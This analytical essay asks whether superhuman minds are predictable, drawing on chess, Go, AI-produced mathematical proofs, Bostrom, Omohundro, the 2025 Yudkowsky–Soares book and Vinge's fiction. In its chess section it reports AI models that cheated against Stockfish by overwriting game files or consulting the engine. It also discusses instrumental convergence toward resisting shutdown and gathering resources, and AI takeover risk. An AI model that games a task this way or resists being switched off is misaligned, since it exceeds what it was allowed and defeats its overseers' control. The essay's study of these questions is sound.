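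Arbital suggests that we could infer an agent's unknown goal from what its earlier actions had in common. This works well for people, whose goals we already roughly know. With a mind less like ours, many goals would fit the same record. A machine that had won a thousand chess games might want to win at chess or to please whoever was watching, and we couldn't tell from those games what it would do if no one were watching.

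The rules matter because they limit what the stronger player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice can be sure of this because the program is known to be narrow. Fortune (2025) reported an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, told several AI models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and had them enter their moves through direct access to a computer. Many of them cheated, by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the game's files. Nobody could have predicted this from the players' strength at chess alone, but someone who knew that the models were trying to win and could control the computer might have guessed it. In the wider world, the only rules that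 a superhuman mind couldn't break are the laws of nature, and we don't know all of them.

A rating summarises results from many games, and nobody has played any against a superhuman mind. Even a measured rating gap applies only to games like those used to measure it. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an amateur who writes as titotal described playing ten games against Stockfish, which started each one without its queen. His rating was about 1,100 and the program's was around 3,500, so in normal games the formula would give him about one point per million games. He lost only one of the ten. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts a pawn at about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth nine pawns, as many players reckon, Stockfish should still have been 600 points ahead, with an expected score of about 0.97 per game.

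The sum fails partly because an extra queen is worth more than its standard value in pawns when the rest of the board is full. Stockfish had also never trained on such positions, as one of titotal's readers pointed out, while titotal could change his style to suit them. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without a queen, and these beat many amateurs at fast chess. So intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, but how much depends on preparation for that particular disadvantage. A newly built superhuman mind with no body and no money would start with a greater disadvantage than a missing queen.

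A high rating can also hide weak spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the program falls short of superintelligence because it sometimes judges a drawn position to be winning and finds its mistake only when somebody takes it through the moves one by one. The essay concludes that a machine doesn't need to be better than us at everything to overpower us. A mind can also be unpredictable without being more capable than we are. Arbital describes an AI that looks for plans where people search badly, so it surprises us despite being less competent overall.

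Even a superhuman mind could not predict some outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so that after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball hits. No mind could plan such a shot in advance. But a good player does well by watching the ball and using the flippers, and a superhuman mind could presumably do the same in more important tasks. We should be more confident that it would succeed at tasks where it could correct its course along the way than at tasks that depend on one long-range forecast.

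In his 1998 reply to Michael Nielsen, Vinge recalled suggesting that after the Singularity people might attain any goal that a human could state, provided someone could objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that were unattainable. Even with those exceptions, the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that we can know nothing about the world after the Singularity.

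### Bostrom's predictions of 1998

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. In his comment on Vinge, he pointed out that this is a strong claim, since it means we couldn't know more than the little we now know about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, he wrote, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

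He offered some predictions instead. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he rejected Vinge's suggestion that we have seen no other civilisations because they are too strange to interact with. He didn't say why it would spread. A mind that wanted only to prove one theorem, or to be left alone, might not. The forecast is more likely to hold if there are many superhuman minds with different aims, because only one of them has to want to expand, and it will end up with most of the territory.

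Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Economists can predict that the price of wheat will rise after a bad harvest without knowing what any buyer is thinking. The method might even work better on superhuman minds, which would presumably make fewer mistakes than we do. Bostrom suspected, however, that there might be no competitors. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI instead predicted a competitive economy with many participants, "not too different from the one we have now". The similarity to today's economy doesn't follow from the competition, because economic theory applies just as well to a market in which nobody will pay for human work as to one in which people prosper.

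Bostrom's most ambitious prediction concerned values. People would create the first superintelligence, or become it, and could influence what it valued. Its technology would then let it shape the world to suit those values, so predicting the distant future might only require finding out what the builders would want. He called this the "track hypothesis", in which each set of values that might plausibly prevail defines a track, and each track ends in whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies those values.

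Bostrom saw some of the difficulties. We might know what a superintelligence valued but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would provide the most of it. Its builders might also make a serious mistake and give it values they hadn't intended. He didn't think it implausible that a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't easily imagine why anybody would build one that did.

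That remark is less convincing now than it was in 1998, when it was natural to picture programmers writing a machine's goals into its code. Developers now train AI systems on text and then on feedback about their behaviour, and they can't just look up which goals have resulted. The builders' values are therefore no longer a reliable guide to what the machine will do. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated giving a machine the intended values as a hard, unsolved problem.

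### Different goals, the same steps

Not knowing a mind's goal matters less if very different goals call for the same steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that they do, and Bostrom developed this idea, usually called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to get it if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes better at thinking, and has more energy and materials. So a mind devoted to proving theorems and a mind devoted to making park benches might both build power stations and resist being switched off.

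Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If we found superconducting cables inside, we could guess that they were there to carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Engineers do something similar when they work out what a part in a rival's product does. We might therefore be surer of a superhuman mind's methods than of its aims, the opposite of what the chess example suggests.

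Omohundro's opening example raises a doubt. He wrote that a chess-playing robot, unless designed very carefully, would resist being turned off and try to copy itself into other machines. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human, and they do neither. A defender can answer that these programs consider only moves on a board, whereas Omohundro meant a machine that knew it was a machine and could plan in the wider world. That is a fair answer, but it means the intermediate aims depend on how a mind is built, not just on how clever it is. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of systems, each doing a limited task, could produce superhuman results. Such a system has nothing to gain by surviving once its task is finished.

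A useful step can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few rob banks, partly because they would probably go to prison. A superhuman mind in a weak position might do better to trade with us than to fight us. This is only partly reassuring, because taking things gets easier and less risky as the mind gets stronger.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in a wide class of simple decision problems, most goals make it best to keep one's options open. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, considers an agent whose desires are selected at random. Gallow found that such an agent would tend to preserve those desires and to make choices that left it more choices later, but he found no similar tendency to gather resources or improve itself. He concluded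 that these results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Neither paper tells us much about a mind whose goals came from training, which might make these intermediate aims more or less common than random selection would.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their forecast of what will happen if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods. They rely heavily on comparisons. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* notes that every chapter opens with a parable, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes three parts, the second of which is built around a story about an AI called Sable.

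If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says that its authors couldn't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. It argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. The title of the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*), is likewise a prediction about the outcome.

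In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, so knowing who is stronger is enough to predict who will probably lose. But a superhuman mind could achieve everything it wanted without harming us, if what it wanted left room for us. Using the chess analogy to predict harm therefore requires a separate argument that the mind's goals would not leave room for us.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Nobody who knew only what selection favoured would have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI will likewise produce goals connected with the training in complicated ways, which engineers can't predict and perhaps couldn't predict even in principle. Their forecast doesn't require knowing which goals an AI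 will have, only that hardly any possible goals are best served by keeping people alive, and that a mind pursuing one of the others would want the resources we live on.

Reviewers attacked this comparison more than the one with chess. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that natural selection rewarded reproduction, not eating sugar. Too much sugar makes people ill and less fertile, so sucralose brings us closer to what selection rewarded. People also haven't developed a boundless appetite for sucralose. The philosopher William MacAskill agreed that evolution shows you don't automatically get what you trained for once conditions change. But he thought it a bad guide to how hard the problem is, because natural selection wasn't trying to produce anything, while developers can test an AI in many situations and correct it as they go. The chimpanzee and the golden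 retriever differ in the same way. The book's argument depends on whether such testing would still work on a mind clever enough to recognise a test.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offered almost no empirical support. They work at Mechanize, a company that would lose a great deal if people took the book's advice, but the complaint is reasonable. Yudkowsky's belief about Kasparov was a good one because a single game could refute it, but nobody can test the book's main forecast without building the thing it warns against. A defender replied in an online discussion that one can argue logically about the risks of something that doesn't exist yet. That is true, but the argument then depends entirely on its premises. Collier wrote in *More Was Possible*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, that the premises were incompletely explained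 and that many of the examples didn't quite make sense.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that many predictions of catastrophe have failed. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari added that someone who is overconfident and has repeatedly predicted doom can still be right. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi".

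Collier also argued that the book needs an intelligence explosion of the kind Good foresaw. In a discussion of her review, *More Was Possible*, one commenter pointed out that Sable considers improving itself this way but decides against it because it hasn't worked out how to make an improved version share its goals. On a related point, the authors had written in their online material that thresholds don't matter much to their argument. In a comment on the rebuttal *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that her wording had been too extreme, but she maintained that the story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AI of this kind and the systems before it.

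Her revised objection affects what anyone could predict. If superhuman minds developed gradually out of weaker ones, people could study the weaker ones' goals and measure how their abilities grew, as a federation rates a young player who improves each year. After a sudden break, none of those measurements would necessarily apply. The authors would answer that even gradual development must end with a machine that people can no longer correct, so the first real test comes when it is too late to learn from failure.

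It is also unclear how much confidence the book's title requires. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's defender said that it seems hard to be more than 90 per cent sure that a race to build superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book had not argued for a 10 per cent chance and that he had not been disputing one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thought that the book left essential matters open. In chess, an expected score of 0.99 comes from a formula that people have checked against a great many games, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are about that confident without any comparable record to check their prediction against.

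## Can people follow the work of machines that already outperform them?

Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016, and in 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. These machines have narrower abilities than the minds Vinge called unknowable, but how well people have followed their work is a partial test of his claim.

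The test is only partial because the conditions are easy. Each machine outperforms people at one kind of work, so it falls well short of Vinge's standard of being smarter in every way. People chose its goal and can check its results, since a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a proof is either valid or not. A superhuman mind might offer none of these advantages. If experts couldn't follow the machines at all even under these conditions, Vinge's claim would look much stronger, but their success wouldn't refute it.

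### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had still developed many human chess concepts. Its way of representing chess was therefore largely recognisable to humans, which learning from self-play did not guarantee.

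That leaves open whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; earlier version 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a list of numbers, with 16,384 in one of the layers they studied. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

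To find the weights, they used the program's own planning. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The team compared this continuation with others that the program had rejected, and looked for weights *w* such that, at every step,

w · z(chosen) > w · z(rejected)

Here *z* is the list of numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For concepts that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. They chose the working set of weights with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero and keeps the concept simple.

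The method produced many candidates, including ideas that people already had and ideas that applied to only one position. To find out which were teachable, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce a concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

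The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first looked for the best continuation in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

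| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on another square, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade human players learn to avoid, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been lost.

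The player who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, and admitted that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. If the improvement was real, the player had learned to use an idea that nobody could describe precisely. Chess players also learn a good deal from each other this way.

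The improvement may not have been entirely real. A difference of one or two puzzles, as with the third and fourth players, could easily be luck, or the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given how many concepts' scores rose and fell, the standard error must be about 0.3 or more, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who were given unrelated lessons, though the team did train some of the pupil programs on random positions for comparison. The players may have learned only that the answer was usually something strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

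Even a much larger study of this kind could show only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, not how much, because the team had selected concepts that another program could learn from examples. But showing that people can learn some of it is enough to count against the strong version of Vinge's claim, if the claim applies to chess at all.

### Go after 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year, and professional Go players began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an observational study of more than 5.8 million recorded moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

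The researchers had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision, 58 billion in all. They scored each human move as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its own best move and after the human's. By this measure, professional play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

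Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game departed from every earlier game in the records. After superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves came earlier in the game than the previous trend would have predicted. They also improved by about 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary moves improved by about 0.6. Novel moves were on average 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones before 2016, and 0.1 points worse afterwards. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, of which each player makes 30. If gains of 0.6 points per move simply added up, they would be worth 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

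Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. When the team left out the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. By the 21st move, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players also got better at replying to opponents who departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

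This is good evidence that the players learned something more general than a list of moves, but it is less clear that they understood why the moves were good. A professional can see that the program's estimate falls whenever she plays a traditional corner pattern, and give up the pattern without finding out what is wrong with it. She would then play better even in new games. Shin and colleagues compared play before and after 2016, so they couldn't establish that the programs made players more adventurous or that being more adventurous made them better. But the change was so abrupt, after so many flat years, that it would be odd if the programs had nothing to do with it.

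### A proof that people made their own

A mathematical proof is supposed to consist of reasons, unlike a chess program's good move, which comes without one. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a conjecture about *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the set of prime numbers. Mathematicians measure the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member *a*. They conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Lichtman, put the limit at about 1.399.

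GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, produced the first proof without human help. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues turned the idea behind it into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The paper's eight authors include Lichtman and Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Start with a number and divide it by one of its factors, chosen at random. Do the same to the result, and continue until you reach 1. The probability of dividing *n* by the factor *q* is

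P(n → n/q) = Λ(q) / log n

where Λ(q) is log *p* if *q* is a power of the prime *p*, and zero otherwise. From 12, you would divide by 2 or by 4 with a probability of 0.28 each, and by 3 with a probability of 0.44. The probabilities always add up to 1.

Each number in the resulting chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that a random chain passes through each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof shows how to make the chain pass through each number *n* from *x* upwards with a probability of almost 1/(n log n). The sum of 1/(a log a) over the set can then be only slightly more than 1, as the conjecture requires.

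Besides checking this, Alexeev and colleagues used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, for which the model had also found the first proof, and a corrected version of a more general conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. They also gave a shorter proof of an earlier theorem by Lichtman. OpenAI's models helped with several of these results, but for the last one the humans contributed the chain and suggested the main lemmas. The humans also wrote the final versions.

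They could also explain why people had missed the idea for so long, and they know where the new method stops working. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which involves no randomness, and an argument that relies only on such chains can't bring the limit below about 1.78. The new method doesn't give the best known constant in a related inequality, and they don't see how to apply it to a version of the problem in which the numbers needn't be whole.

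By any ordinary standard, they understand the proof. The idea was hard to find but easy to teach, as in Yudkowsky's example of the letter, and it turned out to be related to a short proof that David Lubell published in 1966. This case supports Hanson's expectation that the concepts of greater minds could be explained to people. But it is a single idea that fits on a page, and the model had learned its mathematics from human writing. A mind that had developed its own mathematics, as AlphaZero developed its own chess, might be much harder to learn from.

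### Checked by a machine, understood by nobody

Mathematicians can now be sure that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are detailed enough for a computer to check that each step follows from the ones before. A person still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, but doesn't have to read the proof. Math Inc., an AI company, used its own AI system to produce a Lean version of the proof about primitive sets. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao said that making AI systems write in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem of proofs that look convincing but are wrong.

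People were verifying theorems without fully understanding them long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. Others have since checked the theorem in a formal language. Nobody has yet found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand, so we know the theorem is true but have no good short explanation of why.

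OpenAI made this problem much bigger on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

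The proofs had not been fully verified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had formal versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims by then.

Checking the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean mostly takes work, and machines can do much of it. Understanding them is harder to speed up. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years, and nobody is an expert in all the fields they cover. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao had already warned of results arriving faster than people can review and absorb them.

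OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families and said it would pay for workshops on understanding the most important results. Both might help people follow the work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company didn't publish the prompts, though an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to do so. The prompts would show how much help the model had, which matters for judging its ability, but readers who want to understand a theorem need a clear proof more than a history of how the model found it.

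People could at least understand what many of the theorems said. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". He could judge its importance immediately because mathematicians had been asking the question for generations. It would be much harder to recognise the importance of a theorem that answered a question no human had thought of.

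Some mathematicians think human understanding matters more than verified theorems. Collas argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that theorems and proofs are only the "residue" of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding. An engineer who needs a formula may be happy with a proof that only a computer has read. But if Collas is right, the number of known theorems could grow enormously without mathematics making progress. Human mathematicians would then be in much the same position as the scientists in a Ted Chiang story who are reduced to interpreting what superhuman scientists have discovered.

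As of October 2026, it is too early to say that this has happened. The manuscripts had been public for only a day or so when these reports appeared, and specialists often take months or years to absorb a difficult proof by a human. Some human papers have many authors who each know only their own part, so no single person understands the whole paper. Vinge's claim would gain real support if the best specialists still could not understand a formally verified proof after decades, for reasons other than its length.

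### Guessing what the machine will do

The chess study also measured how well people could anticipate AlphaZero, because a grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched the program's. Four of the world's strongest players matched it in a quarter of the puzzles before studying its solutions and in nearly half afterwards. The team had chosen puzzles to illustrate ideas that human games seem to lack, so the players would presumably do better in ordinary positions. Go offers a rough idea of how much better, since 40 per cent of professional moves matched KataGo's choice. These results are roughly what Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect.

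People have sometimes done better at predicting what machines will be able to do and where they will fail. The Decoder notes that Tao correctly predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, though he couldn't have said what its proofs would be. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and it found that KataGo often fails to notice when an opponent is slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. He could predict KataGo's mistake even though it was a far better player overall, but he had learned of the weakness from another program's discovery.

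In these cases people were best at verifying the machines' work and worst at anticipating it in detail. They learned from it when an idea was compact enough to teach and somebody had time to study it. How well they could verify it depended on the subject. A chess player can play out a surprising move to see whether it wins, and a mathematician can have Lean check a proof. If a superhuman mind recommended a new constitution, people would have no comparable way to check whether the recommendation was right.

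## How did Vinge handle superhuman minds in his own fiction?

Vinge thought readers could often catch a hard science fiction writer protecting a plot from superhuman minds. He told Blaschke that the author introduces something to keep the background intelligible. Superhuman minds may not have come along yet, or they may be "forcibly held offstage" or limited in some other way. In notes he added to his 1993 paper about ten years later, printed in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that space adventures could be sorted by how their authors dealt with the problem, and that writers had "a bag of tricks" for it.

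Vinge had been using these tricks since 1966. The simplest is a disaster big enough to set technology back, which he also mentioned to Blaschke. In *The Peace War* (1984), a worldwide authority has suppressed most advanced technology, and Vinge told *Reason* that the Singularity was there, "but far offstage". It is closer to the action in his other stories.

### Minds only a little above ours

The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" is Norman, a chimpanzee whom government scientists have linked to a computer. He escapes from their laboratory, but his cleverness depends on a radio link to the machine, and he loses it as he gets out of range. Vinge was reasoning from a system attribute here, since he asked what a mind could do with a fast connection to a very large memory. Norman is easy to write because the link has raised him only to about the level of his readers. Vinge mentioned at the end what might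 follow from a more radical change, and left it there. (This was the story that Campbell bought before telling him that nobody could write the human sequel.)

In "True Names" (1981) Vinge let human characters become superhuman, but only briefly. Roger Pollack belongs to a group of hackers who meet in a virtual world, where they appear as magicians. The government finds out who he is and forces him to hunt the Mailman, who seems to be taking over the world's computers. The Mailman never talks to anyone directly and answers only after a long delay, so some of the hackers wonder whether he is an alien far out in space. To fight him, Pollack and a hacker called Erythrina seize most of the computing power on earth. Pollack can then take in air traffic, bank payments and much else at once, the way a person takes in a room. After they win, they give the power back.

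The Mailman's delayed replies are the clue to what it is. It is a security program that government researchers left running by mistake, and it lacks the computing power to pass for a person in real time, so it has to prepare each message slowly. This reverses Vinge's idea of weak superhumanity, because the program has something like a human mind but runs much too slowly. An outsider who sees only the messages can't tell a slow mind from a distant one. Vinge worked this out from speed and delay alone, but he described Pollack's enlarged mind by analogy with human senses, as seeing and hearing on a huge scale. He did not describe what Pollack would have thought about if he had stayed that way, or what the Mailman would have become on faster machines.

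Yudkowsky pointed out in the 1998 mailing-list discussion why enhanced people suit a novelist. They have to improve the technology before it can improve them, which takes a long time, so the characters stay close to human for much of the process. A machine that improves itself directly would almost immediately become too intelligent for the author to portray.

Vinge returned to human-level minds in "The Cookie Monster" (2003), which follows in detail the consequences of one system attribute, the ability to copy. Dixie Mae, a new employee on a software company's help desk, receives an email containing details from her childhood that nobody else should know. She and her colleagues discover that they are copies of people, running on a computer. Their owner keeps restarting them to get the same fresh day's work out of them, and they have been leaving messages for their later selves. The restarts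 also stop any of the copies from growing into a mind Vinge couldn't write.

### People who missed it

The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) have skipped the Singularity. They travel forward in time in "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops, and the story is set some fifty million years from now. People who came out of their bobbles after the twenty-third century found the earth empty. About three hundred survivors have gathered to restart civilisation. Somebody murders one of their leaders by leaving her outside while everyone else jumps forward in time, and a detective called Wil Brierson has to find out who did it.

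The survivors also disagree about what happened to everybody else. One is sure that aliens exterminated humanity, while others think humanity destroyed itself or became something greater. The best witness is Tunç Blumenthal, who lived closest in time to the disappearance. In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney summarised Blumenthal's evidence that technology was giving people powers like telepathy and seemed to be joining everyone on earth into a single mind. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* interprets the disappearance as humanity evolving and leaving the earth behind "like an abandoned playground".

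Vinge ingeniously uses the survivors as evidence of technological progress. They left their own times at different dates, and those who left later have far more powerful equipment. Blumenthal, who left last, describes better and better connections between minds, which is reasoning from bandwidth, and the reader has to extrapolate from there. But an invasion, a war or a departure could each have left the planet empty. Brierson catches the murderer, but nobody proves what became of humanity. This is one of the more honest ways to write about something you believe to be unknowable, though it works only because the superhuman minds left nothing behind to explain.

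### A galaxy divided by intelligence

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds and ordinary people exist at the same time but in different parts of the galaxy, because a mind's location limits how intelligent it can be. *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge* (Letson, 2011) briefly describes the four regions, which Vinge called the Zones of Thought.

| Zone | Position | What is possible there |
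|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The core of the galaxy | Even human-level thought fails |
| Slow Zone | Around the core, including Earth | Human minds and travel slower than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Travel faster than light, and much better automation |
| Transcend | Furthest out | Superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers |

The story begins when human archaeologists, working at the edge of the Transcend, accidentally revive a malign Power that has lain dormant for five billion years. The Blight, as it becomes known, starts to take over the civilisations of the Beyond. One ship escapes with children and a "Countermeasure" that may be able to stop the Blight, and lands on a medieval world near the Slow Zone. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, sets out to reach the ship before the Blight does.

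Vinge told Gizmodo, in *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, that the Zones turn the Singularity into a matter of space instead of time. A civilisation reaches it by travelling outwards, so there is no moment after which the human story has to stop. Vinge had wanted interstellar empires since childhood but found that his own optimism about computers ruled them out, as he recalled in the foreword to one of his collections, quoted by Yudkowsky (1998) in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He could write about such empires in the Beyond because the laws of nature there limit computers. A critical essay published by Macmillan, addressed to readers in 2020, calls the result a "describable universe within which stories can be told".

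Vinge knew that the Zones make no physical sense, and told Gizmodo that they rested on "a magical assumption". About a quarter of his manuscript consisted of hidden notes to himself and his consultants, which he published with the text in 1993. In a note on *Chapter 7*, he asks whether he has made it plausible that the Zones should govern both intelligence and faster-than-light travel, and a consultant answers, "Not really, so far". In another, he worries that the Slow Zone ought to allow machines as intelligent as people, since it allows people. His proposed fix was that such machines would be possible there but would take longer to develop than civilisations usually last. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the series, says more simply that artificial intelligence is impossible in the Slow Zone.

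A novelist can impose a limit like this without having to justify it as a forecaster would. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said the Zones gave him "a playing field where I can actually play with the different possibilities". He used the Slow Zone to explore the possibility that superhuman machines never arrive. Technical progress there levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our own time as an "era of failed dreams". In the Depths, where human intelligence fails, humans take the place of the animals in the comparison. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, tells Ravna how his fleet flew towards the core looking for older and wiser races. The ships lost touch with one another, and the survivors blamed faulty components. "We must have been right at the edge, staggering around at about IQ 60," he says. He thinks his own meddling with the life support probably killed them.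 Because Pham's mind had fallen below the reader's, the reader can follow exactly what he could no longer understand, which would be impossible with a mind above the reader's own.

### Applied theology

People in the Beyond trade with Powers, suffer from them and study them, in a field they call Applied Theology. The chapter in which Ravna first meets Pham shows what the field can and can't do. Ravna works at Relay, a communications hub whose largest customer is now a Power called Old One. It uses almost five per cent of Relay's capacity, and ninety per cent of the remote requests to the archive come from its account. Ravna's employer, Grondr, has no idea why it wants so much information, but he knows that it can outbid everyone else, that it will probably soon be gone, and that his ordinary customers will leave if he keeps giving it what it asks for.

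Grondr's problem is in effect one of bandwidth, and he solves what he can of it without reading Old One's mind. He also relies on statistics. His staff have classified Old One as a variant of "the Type 73 pattern", and Powers of this type are rarely malicious. People in the novel have met many Powers and can compare them, which gives them a great advantage over anyone speculating about superhuman minds on earth. They can estimate how likely a Power is to be malicious without understanding its mind, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without explaining any of the fires.

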